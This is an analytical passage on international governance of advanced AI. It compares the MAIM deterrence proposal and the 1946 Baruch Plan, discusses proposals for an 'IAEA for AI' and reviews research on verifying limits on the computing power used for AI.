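How steep the gradient is for AI depends partly on how well nuclear deterrence holds up. A nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can still inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker as long as AI can't threaten its submarines and mobile missiles, and that limits what the leader can do with its lead. If AI can threaten them, the leader might gain what Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough for complete world domination.

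### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a full analogy between AI and nuclear deterrence, which the agenda doesn't. It argues that major powers may soon deter one another from trying to build superintelligence, and calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to fear a rival's attempt because the rival could lose control of the superintelligence or gain a decisive advantage from it. The state could respond with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or physical attacks on the rival's facilities. If every major power expects others to wreck such a project, none has much reason to start one.

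Mutual assured destruction lets both sides build and keep nuclear weapons but deters their use, whereas MAIM would deter both sides from building the technology at all. Its closest nuclear precedents are therefore attacks on weapons programmes, such as the one Eliot wanted to threaten in 1949 or the American and Israeli Stuxnet operation against Iran's Natanz facility. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet because it exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities.

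Such a threat works only if the state making it can detect what it is trying to prevent. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are fairly easy to detect from outside, but Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI developments to be harder to verify. A dangerous training run may look much like a commercial one, and a state that can't tell them apart may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The states also need to agree roughly on where the line is. The use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, whereas AI systems may improve in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe pointed out that judgements about AI safety may depend heavily on theory, and that each competitor may come to see its own work as safer than everyone else's. Under MAIM, a government could believe it was well short of the line while its rival was preparing to strike.

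Finally, the threat has to be believable. A threat of cyberattack may be, since states already carry out cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a working deterrence regime would prevent a race, but objects that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives this objection some support, because in the model enough investment in finding software flaws eventually favours the defender. The agenda also notes in a footnote that Eric Schmidt, now one of MAIM's proponents, had conjectured that AI would favour the defence in cyber conflict, which lends the objection some further support.

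Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a dynamic, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They argue that states already have the means and motive to threaten one another's AI projects, and that careful management could discourage dangerous projects while preventing escalation. This is a fair answer to the charge of advocacy, but it doesn't solve the problems of detecting hidden projects and clarifying vague thresholds.

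Three years before MAIM, Dafoe discussed using force to end an AI race and warned that this could be as risky as the race itself. He also compared such a race to nuclear brinkmanship, in which each side accepts more and more risk until one gives way. In a simple model of brinkmanship, the players on average use up a third of what they expect the prize to be worth. Dafoe calculates that if a leader thinks winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, that leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. He expects real leaders could do much worse, because they may be overconfident, unable to see how much risk the other side is taking, or unwilling to back down when honour is at stake.

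## The Baruch Plan and international control of AI

Rivals can also try to end a race by agreement. Dafoe calls it imperative to look for ways to avoid or end an AI race, and he ranks the options from least to most formal: unwritten norms, non-binding agreements, treaties, and institutions with their own staff. Norms can arise without anyone's explicit consent, but they tend to be crude. An institution can settle unclear cases and check compliance, but states must already cooperate a good deal to create one.

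He conjectures that six conditions make cooperation over transformative AI more likely, and judges how AI compares with other fields on each.

| Cooperation is more likely when | AI compared with other fields, in Dafoe's 2018 judgement |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in a deal | Possibly better, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better, since China and the West got on fairly well for rivals in an arms race |
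| They agree on what a deal should contain | Worse |
| Compliance is easy to verify, quickly and publicly | Worse, though technical work might help |
| A party loses little if the other side cheats | Worse, though technical work might help |
| Neither side gains much by cheating | Worse |

The danger from cheating depends partly on *breakout time*, which is how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to gain a dangerous capability. It also depends on whether governments can predict that the next few years of progress will be harmless, and AI has since advanced too quickly for them to assume that.

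Dafoe then describes four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest:

- A *safety agency* sets standards. He considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states need a common understanding of what counts as compliance.
- A *verifier* modelled on the World Trade Organization or the IAEA also rules on violations and authorizes states to punish them with sanctions.
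- An *enforcer* has enough power of its own to make states comply.
- An *Atomic Development Authority* for AI controls the dangerous materials itself. It would have a monopoly on developing militarily strategic AI, largely outside the great powers' control.

The labels are slightly imprecise. Dafoe takes his description of the safety agency's job from the IAEA's statute, so the IAEA is a precedent for both of the weaker bodies. The real IAEA also reports violations to the UN Security Council rather than authorizing sanctions itself, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response.

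Dafoe cites the Baruch Plan as a failure to learn from and the efforts that led to the 1972 ABM Treaty as a success. The Baruch Plan was far more ambitious, because its American planners wanted in 1946 to put all nuclear technology under an international body. The 1972 treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, and each used its own satellites to check on the other. Even this more modest treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

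### The plans of 1946

The Baruch Plan grew out of a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department commissioned in January 1946. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, led the consultants who wrote it, and Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. They assumed inspection alone would never be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous activity and license the safe ones to nations. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Authority was also to do its own research because a body that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognize new threats.

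The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that if governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would come out far ahead. In Dafoe's terms, this was an attempt to limit the loss from being cheated. As a much weaker safeguard, the consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a gamble on a speculative technical fix, and other scientists criticized it soon after the report came out.

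President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher and friendlier to business. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He left mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources an early step. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the changes partly to caution about Soviet cheating and partly to vanity, since Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report.

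Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before it could reliably detect a secret Soviet programme.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed this out at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was crucial, which made it hard for him to concede the point.

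### The dispute over stages

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, shows that Lilienthal's consultants originally left out a timetable for the transfer because they thought it would imply distrust of the Soviet Union and make the plan look too American. Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and depended on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith, after which the United States could still stop.

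The Soviets saw the same timetable quite differently. They would reveal their uranium and facilities near the beginning, while the United States could keep making bombs and hand them over only at the end. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had just two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. If the deal collapsed halfway, the United States would have gained a list of targets and given up very little. Under Gromyko's timetable, a collapse would have left the United States without bombs while the Soviet Union kept its secrets.

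Smaller steps can ease this problem if the two sides give up roughly equal amounts at each step. That was very hard to arrange when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had only a secret programme. The two governments also disagreed about what each concession was worth.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946), with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's *international control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although Wu follows the talks until November 1949.

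Better terms, such as a fairer timetable, might have made the Soviet refusal more embarrassing, but they probably wouldn't have prevented it. Documents from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he followed the negotiations closely. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to his delegation warned that the Soviet side seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But according to Wu, Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites and offered almost nothing on hidden ones. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

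### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure *overdetermined*, meaning it had more than enough causes. Besides Stalin's determination and the problem of stages, they cite conflicts over Europe and Iran, Soviet spying, and American confidence in a long monopoly, based partly on forecasts like Groves's. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough to prevent the failure.

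One obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer as a general explanation for why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to be sure its rival isn't cheating, but whatever the rival shows may also help someone attack it. The United States needed wide access to Soviet territory to rule out a secret bomb, but that access would have exposed Soviet factories to bombers and the Soviet political system to outsiders. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied one government without looking like an existential threat to the other.

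The alternative histories in which they think control might have succeeded are remote. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps under a different leader, or its interests might have conflicted less with those of the United States. The two countries might have been equal in nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Leaders might have been far more worried about a long arms race. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats, though that would hardly count as successful cooperation.

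They also draw lessons about domestic politics:

- Radical proposals can become official policy after a shock. Nobody proposed comparable control of other weapons in the 1940s.
- Support for them can be shallow. Some hard-headed officials backed international control because it was popular and because they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed.
- Secrecy makes for bad decisions. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, when the United States had about seven at the end of that year.
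- The public can hold views that pull in different directions. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.
- Experts can shape a plan and then lose control of it. Baruch's appointment took the atomic scientists by surprise, and they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers would run atomic energy at home.

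Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that reformers look for officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest case for international control just before he retired, when doing so carried little personal risk.

This history supports the hope expressed in the agenda that fear of a catastrophe can make governments consider institutions they would normally dismiss. It weakens the hope that a shared danger will be enough, because many American officials didn't fear an arms race and Stalin apparently didn't either. It also shows how fast trust can disappear, since the two countries had been allies until the summer of 1945. Denaturing is a reason to be cautious about expecting technology to solve the verification problem.

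Nearly all of Dafoe's six conditions were missing at once, so the case can't show which matters most. Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven differences between 1946 and today. Several make AI harder to control: private companies play a leading role, accident risks are subtler, and there may be no Hiroshima to show the danger before governments have to act. Others are more encouraging. Writing in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers had less directly opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946 and knew much more about each other. They also described AI research as more open than nuclear research, but leading AI companies have since become much more secretive.

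### Weaker institutions

The IAEA, created in 1957, was much weaker than the institution Oppenheimer had wanted. Summerscales explains that President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons, and that the IAEA was to regulate and oversee nuclear materials, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have owned them. By then uranium had turned out to be fairly common, so controlling every mine was no longer practical.

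In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager base a strategy for technology races on this exchange. A leader shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stop racing, so the laggard gets some of the benefits without taking dangerous shortcuts. The strategy keeps the nuclear bargain without international ownership. But the shared knowledge can help the laggard race later. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons. The risk may be greater for AI because so much of the knowledge needed to build a useful system is also needed to build a dangerous one.

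Dafoe returned to the subject in 2023 in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, co-written with Lewis Ho and others. The paper proposes a commission to build scientific consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The standards organization combines the two weaker bodies from the 2018 agenda. The most ambitious nuclear model is absent, since none of the four institutions would act as an enforcer or have a monopoly on dangerous AI.

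Trager and another group of co-authors, also writing in 2023, draw mainly on civil aviation and shipping as models. They propose an international organization that would certify whether a country regulates its civilian AI developers properly. Other countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips. The proposal keeps the Baruch Plan's idea of outside checks but leaves the inspection of companies to national regulators. Countries would risk losing access to markets instead of facing punishment through the Security Council, and no single country could veto that loss of access. The scheme does not cover military AI, where Dafoe expected the strongest pressure to race.

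### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect and audit the most capable projects. Supporters can point out that the IAEA began with limited powers and developed its inspections over decades. They also argue that inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, because training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

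Critics reply that chips are a poor substitute for uranium. The same data centre can train a dangerous system or run an online shop, and a thief can copy a finished AI model, which is impossible with plutonium. AI inspections may also expose more than nuclear ones. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or car industry, which helps to explain why so many states tolerate nuclear inspections. AI is spreading through intelligence work, logistics and commercial products, so an AI inspector might learn about all of them. Cold War talks on banning anti-satellite weapons ran into a similar problem when Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as a civilian vehicle.

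Both sides have a good point, but the comparison has another weakness. The IAEA checks other countries but has never limited the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. An IAEA for AI could therefore be a reasonable way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but do little about a race between the United States and China. The bilateral treaties of the 1970s are a closer precedent for that race.

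### Verifying limits on computing power

Recent research on verification tries to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. In a 2025 report on international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Ideally, a device could confirm that a data centre was following the rules without revealing the model or the data. A state might then accept checks it would refuse from a human inspector. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. Each government would also have to trust that its rival hadn't tampered with the devices.

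A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer that obeyed the original limit could build a system that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the limit was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and breakout times would shrink.

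Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting progress towards superintelligence, recognise this problem in a draft agreement from November 2025. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China track chips, cap the scale of training and ban research that would make the cap ineffective. Of recent proposals, this one most resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and it faces a similar difficulty because policing research is more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

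Verification looks more achievable than it did in 2018, at least for very large projects, but the planners of 1946 relied too heavily on the same kind of technical promise. Trust, meanwhile, has declined. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder to describe their relationship as relatively cooperative. Both countries still signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and a year later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Dafoe says international cooperation often begins with norms like these, which have no verification.

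The export restrictions also complicate any future treaty based on chips. They show that a few governments can control the supply, but they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. They may also lead Chinese officials to see an American proposal for international control much as Soviet officials saw Baruch's, as an attempt by the leading country to preserve its lead.
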